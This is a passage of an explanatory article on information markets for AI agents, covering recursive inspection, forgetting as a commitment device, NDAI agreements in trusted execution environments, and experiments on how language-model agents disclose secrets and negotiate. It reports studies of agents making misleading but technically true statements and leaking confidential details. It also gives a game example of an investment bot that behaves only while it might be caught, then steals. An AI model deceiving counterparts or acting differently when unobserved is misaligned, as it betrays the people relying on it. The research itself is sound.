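2. An agent reads the offers. Before choosing, it posts a question of its own, about which of them to buy, and sellers reply with offers of context.
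3. Another agent reads the offers of context and can ask for more context in turn, down to a depth fixed in advance.
4. The deepest agent chooses first. It has read every offer on every level, and it decides which of the deepest ones to buy.
5. The agent one level up chooses next. It sees the offers on its own level and the levels above, along with whatever the deeper agent bought, but not what the deeper agent declined.
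6. The choices continue up to the principal, who receives everything the agents bought and makes the original decision.

Game theorists call this a game of imperfect recall because the player makes later choices after forgetting some of what it knew earlier.

Suppose one nat is worth $1,000 to the manufacturer, the claim costs $30 and the context costs $10. An agent with one level of inspection thinks the claim is worth $311 and buys it. Judged with the context, the purchase leaves the manufacturer $77 worse off on average, with $47 lost to the poorer forecast and $30 to the price. With a second level, the agents buy both items for $40. The items are worth $44 together, so the manufacturer gains $4.

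### What the theorem covers

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that recursive inspection has the highest expected payoff of all protocols that respect payment. In these protocols, a decision can depend on information bought at deeper levels, but not on deeper offers that nobody paid for. The proof starts with any such protocol and replaces its decision rules one at a time with those of recursive inspection, beginning with the principal's final decision. No replacement lowers the expected payoff, because each new rule picks the best choice available with the same information.

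The result holds only on average, before the buyer knows what sellers will offer. In hindsight, a buyer would always have done better to take the right action without paying for the facts that led to it.

The theorem also doesn't model how sellers would respond to the protocol. Suppose the context in the battery example costs $60 instead of $10. The deepest agent should still buy it, because otherwise the agent above would see only the persuasive claim and buy that, for an average loss of $77. Buying both costs $90 for information worth $44, a loss of $46. A seller could therefore profit by offering a misleading claim under one name and the correction under another. Letting the deepest agent send the agent above only the advice "don't buy" would prevent this, but then the buyer would be using the context without paying for it.

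A lone decision-maker who always chooses optimally can't lose from extra information, because it can ignore it, but extra information can hurt when other agents react to it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving AI agents more information about each other. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. When the agents knew everyone's exact values and costs instead of just their ranking, the share of the possible gains they achieved fell from 94.6% to 64.1% with Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4% to 62.1% with Grok 4.7. The agents had demanded better prices for themselves, and profitable trades fell through. More detail sometimes helped, as when two agents exchanged goods directly and Claude Sonnet 5's result rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. These agents learned each other's valuations and weren't buying facts, but a buyer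 who posts a question to the market also gives sellers a clue about what the answer is worth to it.

### Agents that are not ideal reasoners

The theorem assumes a Bayesian buyer, one that assigns a probability to everything relevant and updates those probabilities correctly. The model handles lies by assuming that the buyer learns only that a seller said something, not that it is true. The buyer then has to know how often sellers would make such a statement if it were false.

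Agents selling information may often mislead buyers. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargain over groceries. When only one agent knew both sides' price limits, it typically made misleading but technically true statements, and the other agent was slightly too trusting. The uninformed agent still usually got the better price. But training models to maximise profit made them both stronger bargainers and less honest. Companies that train agents to sell information might get the same result.

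Updating beliefs correctly is also difficult. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models all the relevant probabilities and asked them to revise their beliefs as evidence came in. The models did badly without step-by-step reasoning, but with it they came close to the exact answer on simpler problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro could also handle problems that have no exact formula once it could run code. In an information market, though, the agent has to estimate the probabilities itself, such as how often impressive battery tests turn out to have used tiny cells.

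In the same paper, Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers contradicted each other. When they asked in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule of probability they tested in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of scenarios and the open model Gemma 4 in one out of 30. Recursive inspection has to keep its agents separate, because none may know what the agent below it declined. The deeper agent passes up what it bought but not its probability estimates, so two levels could easily judge the same claim by inconsistent standards.

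Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a working server where people can post questions, sell answers and start recursive inspections, with bots supplying some of the context. They published screenshots but no measurements, so nobody has yet shown how much a second or third level of inspection improves real decisions. They also adapted the idea to AI training by rewarding a model for statements that improve a human's decision, with the improvement judged after all the statements are in. In their own example, the model may withhold a true claim if a cheap objection would defeat it and answering the objection would cost too much.

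### The cost of each level

If inspection took no time or computing, an ideal buyer would never want to stop, because it expects to gain from each further look and can ignore whatever doesn't help. In practice each level takes both, so the buyer has to limit how many levels it goes. In the 2024 post, Pallavi Sudhir suggested making sellers bid for the agent's attention. The agent considers the highest bidder's offer only if the bid covers the cost of reading it, and it keeps the money whether or not it buys. This would also discourage sellers from flooding the market with worthless context.

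For a seller with a secret, the larger drawback is that each level of inspection lets more agents read the offer. Nobody can point out what is missing from a claim without knowing the claim, and in the paper's simplified pseudocode the question sent to sellers of context includes the original offers. This is harmless if the offer is a fault rate for kitchen appliances. But if it is the recipe for the battery additive, the people best able to supply context are other battery chemists, including the inventor's rivals. Their seller agents would have to read the recipe under the same restrictions as the buyer agent, and then forget it too. The paper doesn't explain how to guarantee this. One version of its abstract borrows from earlier work the idea that a language model buyer can simply "forget" what it inspects.

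Adding agents can also make leaks harder to see. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested whether AI systems leaked unnecessary details from confidential records while doing office tasks. The systems used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Single agents leaked such details in their final output 43.2% of the time. Teams of agents did so 27.2% of the time, but their rate rose to 68.9% when messages between agents and shared memory were also counted. An inventor who checked only what reached the principal would miss most of these leaks.

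A deeper chain may also leak more. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) studies chains in which each agent holds its own secret and passes its output to the next. If each output reveals at most ε about that agent's secret, the paper's upper limit on what the final output reveals about all the secrets together is (2^*N* − 1)ε for *N* agents, or 7ε for three agents and 31ε for five. Actual leakage may be far lower, and the formula doesn't carry over exactly to recursive inspection, where several agents read the same secret. In the paper's analysis, the first agent in the chain contributes most to the limit because its output passes through all the others. In recursive inspection, the first agent to choose is the deepest one, which has read every offer.

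## Economic models of credible forgetting: Conditional Recall and NDAI agreements

The Information Bazaar and recursive inspection both depend on agents forgetting what they decline to buy, and in both designs the software makes them forget. Forgetting is more useful if outsiders can verify it, because they can then rely on it when deciding how to act. Economists call anything that binds a person's future behaviour a commitment device. In *Conditional Recall*, published in October 2025, Christoph Schlegel and Xinyuan Sun present a general model of forgetting as a commitment device. Eight months earlier, Stephenson and colleagues had published a narrower model, in which AI agents bargain over a secret invention inside a TEE.

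### A pill that others can see

Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill, X, that erases whichever memories its taker chooses. It stands for technology such as a TEE that can make an AI agent forget. They define the pill's effect using information sets. An information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart when making a choice, so the player has to choose the same thing in all of them. Before an inspection, "the additive works" and "the additive is useless" are in one information set for the battery manufacturer. The inspection separates them, and the pill puts them back in one set.

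Someone who takes the pill remembers having taken it, so his knowledge doesn't return exactly to what it was before he learned the secret. Taking it teaches him nothing new, and he can't later recover what he has forgotten. It has the same effect whether he takes it before or after learning the secret. He can use it only once, and everyone else sees him do it. The nearest real equivalent is a one-time program, which runs once and then destroys its secrets. Practical versions need special hardware such as a TEE.

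### A refund for forgetting

The paper's example is a spy who wants to sell the KGB, the Soviet security service, a list of American agents. For the battery additive, the same scheme would go like this:

1. The manufacturer pays the full price to an intermediary.
2. The inventor reveals the recipe.
3. If the manufacturer likes it, the manufacturer keeps the recipe and the inventor gets the money.
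4. If not, the manufacturer takes the pill, and only then does the intermediary return the money.

In the spy story, the KGB also holds the seller in custody until it gets its money back. A buyer who has already forgotten the secret needs some guarantee like this, because he has nothing left to bargain with.

The scheme gives the manufacturer a reason to choose honestly. Suppose the price is $300,000. After reading the recipe, the manufacturer can keep it or give it up for a refund. It will keep a recipe worth $500,000 and return one worth $50,000. Pretending to be disappointed gains it nothing, because it can't get a refund and still keep the recipe.

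The scheme would fail if the manufacturer could take the pill in private, because it could claim to have forgotten, collect the refund and use the invention anyway. The inventor would foresee this and refuse to give refunds, so the manufacturer would have to buy the invention before seeing it. With an AI agent, the inventor relies on attestation instead of watching someone take the pill.

The KGB can also make the seller take the pill, so that she can't sell the names to anyone else. *Reselling Information* (2020) explains why a buyer would want this. Neither the seller nor the buyers can promise not to resell information, and every buyer becomes a competitor of the original seller. The paper proposes that the seller collect payment from all but one buyer before releasing anything. A battery inventor can hardly forget her own recipe, so a manufacturer that wants to be the only user would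 still need a contract or a patent.

Visible forgetting can also serve as a threat. In another example, a carpet seller asks $10,000 for a rug that he values at $2,000, and a buyer who would pay up to $12,000 offers $4,000. Each pretends to be stubborn, and they waste time until one gives in. If the buyer openly takes a pill that keeps erasing how long he has been bargaining, the seller can't wear him down by waiting, so the seller accepts $4,000 at once. The result assumes that the seller has no such pill.

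Sometimes forgetting works only if everyone does it. Schlegel and Sun describe a gang that kills any shopkeeper who offers it too little, to frighten the others. One shopkeeper who forgets the murders gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten those who remember. If all of them forget together while the gang watches, violence no longer builds a reputation, and the gang accepts small payments. Similarly, if a company has several AI agents, an inventor gains little when one agent forgets the invention but another has a copy.

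### When remembering is a disadvantage

So far, forgetting has mostly served to reassure a seller, but it can also benefit the one who forgets. *Conditional Recall* shows this with an example from the computer engineer Wei Dai. A customer visits a pharmacy on two days and wants at most one pill each day. A pill is worth the same amount to him on both days. The pharmacist doesn't know that amount and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

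If the pharmacist remembers the customer, she charges him more on the second day if he bought on the first, because he must value the pill highly. But the customer knows this, and will buy on the first day only if the price is low enough to make up for it. In equilibrium, which means that neither can do better by changing plans alone, the first price is 0.3. The second is 0.6 for a customer who bought and 0.3 for one who didn't. A customer who values the pill at exactly 0.6 gains 0.3 whether he buys on the first day or waits, so customers who value it more buy on the first day and those who value it less wait.

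If the pharmacist takes the pill and forgets the customer, she charges 0.5 on both days. The table shows what each kind of customer pays in total.

| Value of a pill to the customer | Share of customers | Pays if she remembers | Pays if she forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20% | 0.3, for one pill | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10% | 0.3, for one pill | 1.0, for two pills |
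| Above 0.6 | 40% | 0.9, for two pills | 1.0, for two pills |

With memory she earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. Without it she earns 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50. (The sum printed in the paper swaps the weights 0.4 and 0.3, which would give 0.39, but its total of 0.45 is right.)

The pharmacist gains from forgetting because it stops her from exploiting what she learns, so customers no longer hold back. But no customer is better off when she forgets, and most of those who value the pill at more than 0.3 are worse off. Their average surplus falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

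Using a longer-running model, *The curse of knowledge* (Laussel, Long and Resende, 2020) similarly found that a monopolist earns more by charging everyone the same price than by collecting coarse information about customers from their purchases. According to a summary by AMSE, the economics school in Aix-Marseille, whether knowledge hurts the firm depends on how accurately it can profile its customers.

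A manufacturer that inspects inventions is in a similar position to the pharmacist. After each inspection it would gain by keeping what it learned, and inventors who expect this stay away. If it can show inventors that it forgets, it sees inventions it otherwise wouldn't. Here the inventors gain too, because they make sales.

In some games, memory makes everyone worse off. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who is considering an investment bot named Bobble. She starts with a free trial, during which Bobble has no access to her money. If Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over, trying to steal is risky, because Alice may catch it while there is nothing to take. Bobble therefore behaves well, and Alice can trust it. If Bobble has perfect recall, it will behave during the trial and steal the money afterwards. Alice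 expects this and walks away, so neither of them gains from the investment. Berker and colleagues prove that for any fraction, however small, there is a game in which giving one player perfect recall cuts every player's payoff to that fraction of its original value or less.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) applies the idea to an AI system that selects blood donors. People would be reluctant to tell it their medical history or HIV status unless its makers had built it to forget.

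### An inventor with no protection

Stephenson and colleagues call their arrangement an NDAI agreement, a play on NDA and AI. In their model, an inventor has an invention worth ω to an investor. She knows ω, but the investor knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If she keeps the invention to herself, she can earn only a fraction α₀ of its value, perhaps because she has no factory. She can disclose any part of the invention, and ω̂ is the value of the part she discloses.

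If the investor pays a price *P* for the disclosed part, the payoffs are:

inventor: *P* + α₀(ω − ω̂)  investor: ω̂ − *P*

If the investor takes the disclosed part without paying, they are:

inventor: α₀(ω − ω̂)  investor: ω̂

The investor is always better off by *P* if it doesn't pay. The inventor foresees this. Every part she discloses costs her a fraction α₀ of its value and earns her nothing, so she discloses nothing. She ends up with α₀ω and the investor with 0. For an invention worth 0.5 and an α₀ of 0.2, the possible outcomes include these:

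| Outcome | Inventor | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| She discloses nothing | 0.10 | 0 |
| She discloses everything, and the investor takes it | 0 | 0.50 |
| She discloses everything, and the investor pays 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Both prefer the last outcome to the first, but without protection they can't reach it.

In practice, people do sell unprotected ideas, so the market does not always collapse this way. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) shows how such sales can work when two buyers compete. The seller reveals part of her idea for free and puts up a bond, such as her own money or a low salary combined with stock options. The buyers then offer contracts that pay her well if the buyer she chooses is the only firm to succeed, but she loses the bond if that buyer earns nothing. A seller with little left to reveal would probably lose the bond, so only a seller with a valuable idea would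 give part of it away on those terms. The buyers infer from the free part how good the rest is, and compete for it.

The outcome in this model depends on the seller's wealth. The smaller the bond she can post, the more she has to give away, and with no bond the method fails. In Anton and Yao's earlier model, from 1994, a seller reveals everything to one buyer and gets paid because she could still tell its competitor. Stephenson and colleagues assume only one buyer and no bond, so their comparison fits a poor inventor with one interested investor. An inventor with savings and two interested manufacturers would have less to gain from a TEE.

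### Bargaining inside the TEE

In an NDAI agreement, both sides delegate the negotiation to AI agents in a TEE. The protocol has five steps:

1. The inventor learns the value of her invention.
2. Each side decides whether to use the TEE. If either refuses, they are back in the unprotected situation.
3. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives her agent the invention, or as much of it as the TEE can protect.
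4. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain. The investor's agent makes an offer or exits. The inventor's agent accepts the offer if it matches the agreed split, and otherwise exits.
5. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor together. If either exits, or a time limit passes, the TEE deletes the session.

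To find the price, Stephenson and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose the inventor discloses everything and the investor gets *b*. The inventor then gets ω − *b*, which is ω − *b* − α₀ω more than she would have alone. The product to maximise is *b*(ω − α₀ω − *b*), which is largest when *b* is half of (1 − α₀)ω. The two sides therefore split the gain from the deal equally, and the inventor's share of the invention's value is:

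θ = (1 + α₀)/2

With α₀ = 0.2, θ is 0.6. For the invention worth 0.5, the inventor would get 0.10 without a deal, and the deal creates another 0.40. Each side gets half of the 0.40, so the price is 0.30 and the investor gains 0.20.

The paper's main theorem is that if the agents are perfect and the TEE can protect the whole invention, the inventor discloses everything, the investor pays θω, and both are better off than without the TEE. Inside the TEE, the inventor loses nothing by disclosing, and her share grows with the amount disclosed. If the two sides decide at the same time whether to use the TEE, both refusing is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by opting in alone. A new system could therefore remain unused. Stephenson and colleagues overlook this second equilibrium when they call full disclosure the only one.

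The theorem also leaves out fraud. In the model, an agent can disclose only part of an invention's value but can't exaggerate it, so a seller can't present false test results. The model also assumes that the inventor's agent will disclose freely once it is safe to do so. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment that put language models in the inventor's role, with a summary of the economic model in their instructions.

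### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several, each run by a different provider. Each TEE holds an encrypted share. Any *k* of the providers can reconstruct the secret by combining their shares, while fewer than *k* learn nothing. The security bound Φ is the highest value a secret can have without giving *k* providers an incentive to steal it.

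Let *p* be the chance that somebody detects a breach of one TEE, and *C* the penalty to each provider if that happens. With independent breaches, the chance that nobody detects any of the *k* breaches is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Each thief then gets an equal share of the secret, worth ω/*k*. Otherwise each loses *C*. Stealing doesn't pay if:

(1 − *p*)^*k* × ω/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) × *C*

Solving for ω gives the bound:

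Φ = *kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)/(1 − *p*)^*k*

| Providers needed (*k*) | Φ if *p* = 0.1 | Φ if *p* = 0.01 | Φ if *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11*C* | 0.010*C* | 0.001*C* |
| 3 | 1.12*C* | 0.092*C* | 0.009*C* |
| 5 | 3.47*C* | 0.26*C* | 0.025*C* |

When *p* is small, Φ is roughly *k*²*pC*. Adding providers raises this bound in two ways, because more providers must split the proceeds of a theft and there are more breaches to detect. But the bound is also proportional to *p*, so it is zero if nobody ever detects a breach.

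If an invention is worth more than Φ, the inventor discloses only the part that the TEEs can protect. Suppose Φ is 0.3 in the example above. She sells a part worth 0.3 for 0.18 and keeps the rest, which is worth 0.04 to her, for a total of 0.22, which is still more than 0.10. But a recipe of one additive and one temperature is hard to split into a part to sell and a part to keep.

In an appendix, Stephenson and colleagues give an estimate in dollars, assuming that the market for TEE cloud services will bring in $15 billion a year at a 25% profit margin. With a 10% discount rate, those profits are worth $37.5 billion today. Five providers share them equally, and a provider caught stealing loses its whole share, so *C* is $7.5 billion. They set *p* at 0.005 and require three providers to collude. They also assume that conspiracies are easier to detect than separate breaches, so they raise the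 exponent from 3 to 9. The result is about $1.03 billion, based on assumptions they call "somewhat ad hoc".

Most of that figure comes from the exponent. With independent detection, the same numbers give a limit of about $340 million on the value of a secret that can be protected. With a single TEE, the limit is about $38 million.

The independence of the TEEs is doubtful because different cloud companies buy their processors from the same few makers. One flaw can expose all of them, so breaking into three TEEs may be hardly more difficult than breaking into one. Detection is also doubtful. In November 2025, a newsletter by Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device to read what passes between the processor and the memory in current Intel and AMD systems. The machine's owner could do this in private. If that owner is the battery manufacturer,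 it has no cloud business to lose, so *C* would be much smaller.

Splitting the secret also conflicts with inspecting it. An agent has to read the whole recipe to judge it, so if the agent runs in an ordinary TEE, that machine holds all of it during the inspection. Stephenson and colleagues suggest multi-party computation, in which several machines compute on shares of the secret without any of them holding the complete text. A language model can run this way, but much more slowly than normal.

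### Agents that offer the wrong price

Stephenson and colleagues also consider an investor's agent that makes mistakes. It offers θω plus a uniform random error between −*E* and *E*. The inventor's agent rejects any offer below θω. A budget cap of θ, the price of the most valuable invention possible, limits overpayment.

With θ = 0.6 and no errors, the investor gains 0.2 on average. In the deals that go through, errors make it overpay by *E*/2 on average. Without a cap, the overpayment cancels this gain when *E* reaches 0.4. With the cap, the investor's payoff stays positive until *E* reaches 0.6.

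Stephenson and colleagues conclude from results like these that the arrangement keeps most of its benefits even with very unreliable agents, but their equations are less favourable. The investor's agent aims at exactly the lowest price that the inventor's agent will accept, so any error on the low side ends the deal. Even tiny errors therefore make half of all deals fail and cut the investor's average gain from 0.2 to 0.1.

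Offering slightly more would recover most of this loss. If errors never exceed 0.02, an agent that adds 0.02 to every offer never bids too low, and the investor gains about 0.18. The paper examines such a premium only for very large errors, up to 2θ. It finds that the premium is profitable only if θ is below one-half, but θ is always above one-half in the model.

The fixed threshold may also be too strict. An inventor who turns down 0.29 because her share should have been 0.30 is left with 0.10. A more flexible agent would accept such offers, but the investor could then deliberately offer less.

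The analysis also assumes that errors average zero. Stephenson and colleagues say that a principal can correct for any consistent bias, for example by telling an agent that overpays to offer less. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) provide evidence on how consistent such biases are. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between AI agents, using nine models from three companies. When a company's models negotiated with each other, the buyer got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

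Those figures don't hold against every opponent, so the right correction depends on the other side's model and may change with the next update. When the best models of different companies negotiated with each other, reversing which one was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. A TEE helps because attestation can identify the models on both sides, and the principals can then test that exact pairing beforehand.

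Model quality mattered more for serious mistakes. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the best in none. A budget cap doesn't stop such deals if the price is within budget. However, *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that bargaining biases persist even in frontier models.

A cap can even make errors more one-sided if the seller's agent learns it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested AI agents negotiating over consumer goods. The researchers told buyer agents not to reveal their budget unless strictly necessary, but many readily revealed it when sellers asked, and they often overpaid afterwards. A safer design would keep the budget out of the instructions given to the investor's agent and have a separate program inside the TEE block any payment above that budget.

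### Setting a budget before knowing the value

The paper's main model sets the budget equal to the invention's value, or to Φ if that is lower. The investor can't do this, because it has to choose the budget before its agent inspects anything. The error analysis instead uses θ, which an investor could work out in the model, where no invention is worth more than 1. This limit is loose, since an agent with a budget of 0.6 can still pay 0.6 for an invention worth 0.1. Real inventions have no known maximum value, so the investor would have to guess even this limit.

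The investor can also use the budget as a bargaining tactic. Suppose it gives its agent only 0.20 for the invention worth 0.5. If the inventor's agent accepts any price above her alternative of 0.10, she gets 0.20 instead of 0.30. With α₀ = 0.2, no inventor's alternative is worth more than 0.20, so the investor wouldn't lose any deals by setting the budget this low. Stephenson and colleagues discuss this tactic and reply that the inventor could respond by revealing less, but that again requires a divisible invention. They also suggest letting each side check the budget before the negotiation starts, which would at least let the inventor refuse to take part.

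### What a failed deal reveals

In the NDAI model, the investor learns nothing from a failed deal. Perfect agents always reach agreement if the invention is worth more to the investor than to the inventor, and agents that make errors fail at random, however good the invention is. In practice, an agent will decline mainly because of what it has read or because the price is too high, so the principal can learn something from a refusal.

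Suppose α₀ is 0.5 and the investor learns that the inventor's agent rejected its full budget of 0.20. If the agent accepts any price above what the inventor could earn alone, that amount must be more than 0.20, so the invention must be worth more than 0.40. The investor's estimate of the invention's average value rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Even though the TEE has deleted the recipe, the investor now has a good reason to put its own chemists to work on electrode additives.

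Zero-knowledge proofs could show that an invention works without revealing how, but Stephenson and colleagues object that even knowing it works can help a competitor. The same objection applies to their own arrangement. The program can reduce the leak by giving the same message at the same time for every failure, without indicating which side exited or why. The investor would not then know whether its agent found the recipe useless or merely too expensive.

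Pill X has the same weakness, because whoever takes it remembers taking it. A buyer who took it to get a refund knows that the information was worth less to him than the price. Schlegel and Sun avoid the problem in their main example by having the buyer decline only when the information would not change what he does next.

The seller can also learn from a failed deal. *Conditional Recall* mentions that a company's share price can jump when investors hear that a larger firm is interested in buying it, and quotes the advice that if an oil company wants to buy your house, there is oil underneath. Schlegel and Sun suggest that negotiators could use the pill to forget such talks. But a TEE that deletes the negotiation can't make the inventor forget that a battery manufacturer asked about her additive.

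## An experiment on whether AI agents will disclose a secret inside protected hardware

The NDAI model assumes that the inventor's agent will reveal the whole invention once it is safe to do so. Enrico Bottazzi and Pia Park tested this assumption on real language models in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, published in March 2026. A language model does the same calculations on an ordinary server as inside a TEE, so its only information about the machine comes from the text in its context window. Bottazzi and Park varied that text and measured how much of an invention the model disclosed.

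### A matching app and a board game

The researchers had first tried to measure whether protected negotiation brings any benefit. They built a prototype dating app in which agents compared two people's private profiles and revealed them only if the people seemed compatible. The profiles varied too much in structure and sensitivity for consistent scoring, so the researchers moved on to Diplomacy, a board game without dice in which players depend on negotiated alliances. In the Diplomacy experiment, the secret was each player's planned moves.

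AI players played one version of Diplomacy with ordinary talks and another with protected talks, whose contents would stay secret unless the players reached a formal pact. Protection led to fewer and weaker alliances, though Bottazzi and Park had expected more and stronger ones. The players also sent fewer messages and played more selfishly. The paper gives no figures for this test. Bottazzi and Park suggest that the models may not have recognised that they were protected. But protection may also have made trust harder to build, because players in ordinary Diplomacy can build it through talks that end without a pact, and protected talks that end that way leave no trace.

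### Two thousand replies about ten inventions

The main experiment was simpler. A model played the seller's agent and wrote a single reply to a buyer's agent that had asked for the full technical details of an invention. Its instructions summarised the economics of NDAI agreements and told it to represent the inventor, weighing progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. The rest of the instructions came in four versions:

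- **No TEE:** the agent is not in a TEE, and others may keep or leak its messages.
- **TEE claimed:** the agent is in a TEE that will erase the negotiation if there is no deal.
- **Attestation passes:** the same claim, but the agent must also call a tool that checks the attestation, and the tool reports success.
- **Attestation fails:** the same claim and tool, but the tool reports failure.

Bottazzi and Park tested ten models on ten inventions in all four versions, five times each, for a total of 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 compared each reply with a list of the invention's confidential details and scored the disclosure from 0 to 1. A reply that named only the general approach scored about 0.2, and one that revealed half of the key details scored 0.5. The table shows the average scores.

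| Seller's model | No TEE | TEE claimed | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
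| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| All ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of a TEE raised disclosure in every model, though barely in Grok 3. A failed attestation lowered disclosure in every model, to well below its level when the instructions stated that there was no TEE. This makes sense because a failed check contradicts the claim of protection and suggests that somebody is lying.

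A passing attestation seems to barely raise disclosure on average, but disclosure by individual models changed a lot in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the older models, the average would have risen from 0.39 to 0.54.

To compare the models, Bottazzi and Park divided the attestation's effect by the combined size of the attestation's and the claim's effects. For Grok 3, the claim added 0.003 and the passing attestation another 0.105, which gives a score of 0.105/(0.003 + 0.105), or 0.97. A score near 1 means the model responded to the attestation and ignored the claim. But Grok 3 still withheld most of the invention. An inventor would care more about the gap between the last two columns of the table, which was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.724.

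GPT-5.2 came closest to full disclosure when the attestation passed, but it was also the least safe when the attestation failed. Its disclosure score was then still 0.437, higher than Claude Opus 4.6's score under any conditions. These scores can understate the harm. If the judge counted the battery additive and its temperature as two equal components, an agent that named only the additive would score 0.5, and the manufacturer could find the temperature by trial and error.

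### When caution is reasonable

Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can recognise danger but can't reliably tell when they are safe. The results support the claim about danger, with exceptions such as GPT-5.2. The claim about safety is harder to establish, because the models had good reasons to withhold the secret.

The experiment didn't use a real TEE. The tool returned a short list of verdicts, such as that the attestation was valid and that the program's fingerprint matched, without a signature the model could check. A thief running an ordinary server could produce the same list, but would have little reason to report a failed attestation. A model that receives only text should therefore take a failure seriously and give a pass little weight. Having the model check a signature wouldn't help much, because the check would run on the same machine it was meant to verify.

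In the economic model, full disclosure is the best strategy only when the TEE protects the whole invention. The agents' instructions mentioned that real TEEs aren't perfectly secure and that the most valuable inventions get only partial protection. An agent that revealed half of an invention and waited for a price could have been following those instructions sensibly. Each run had only one reply, so the experiment can't show whether such an agent would have revealed the rest later.

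Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of whether a model believes its surroundings are secure. A model may believe it is safe and still withhold the secret to bargain, or believe it is unsafe and answer anyway because the buyer asked politely. The high scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 without a TEE look more like a habit of answering questions than a mistaken belief that the machine was secure, since the instructions included a clear warning that messages could leak.

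None of this explains why GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 disclosed less after a passing attestation than after a bare claim, since even weak evidence of safety is no reason for more caution. At least half of the replies by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash after a passing attestation scored zero, though some of their other replies disclosed a great deal. The instruction to check may have led the models to treat the situation as suspicious, or they may have used their only reply to report the result of the check.

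Repeating the experiment in a real TEE would be difficult because nobody outside could read the replies to score them. Researchers could put the judge model inside too and release only its scores.

### Letting ordinary software check the machine

The inventor can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program, rather than a language model, judge the attestation. The recipe stays on her computer while the program checks the processor's signature, the fingerprint and the random number. If any is wrong, the program stops, and no agent receives the recipe. If all are right, it encrypts the recipe and sends it to the TEE, where the agreed software passes it directly to the buyer's agent. Her own agent then only has to negotiate the price.

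This is more reliable than training models to interpret attestations, because the check is a calculation that gives the same answer every time. Bottazzi and Park suggest other remedies, including fine-tuning, better forms of evidence and research on what happens inside the models. Those would be more useful for a personal assistant that already knows many of its owner's secrets and meets unfamiliar agents all day, because there is no single release of a document for a program to control.

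The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funded the experiment, takes the general idea further. Its research programme plan, *Scaling Trust* (2026), proposes to work on secure dealings between agents separately from alignment, and to make progress even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". Software can delete a session or block a payment above the budget, whatever the agents try to do. But it can't determine whether a price within the budget is a good one, and three things still depend on the agent.

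The agent has to stay within its principal's limits, including those that no program enforces, such as a requirement to ask before accepting unusual terms. It also has to report the value of the information truthfully. Each agent has to keep its principal's secrets while the other side questions it. The inventor's agent may reveal the recipe inside the TEE, but if it also reveals the lowest price she would accept, the buyer will offer exactly that.

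### The price of one sentence

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured what such a slip costs. Liu derived five duties from the law on human agents: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. The benchmark has 1,764 scenarios in which an agent negotiates refunds, medical bills, second-hand sales and similar matters for a principal. A fixed program controls the other side's offers. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the program offers exactly that and doesn't change its offer.

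Liu first tried a simple rule-based agent that never disclosed anything and asked permission when it should. It captured 0.70 of the available gain on average, where 0 means a deal at the principal's limit and 1 means the best deal possible. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced this to 0.00. In the earlier example of an invention worth 0.5, the inventor would accept anything above 0.10 and should get 0.30. If her agent stated her limit to this opponent, she would lose the entire 0.20 difference.

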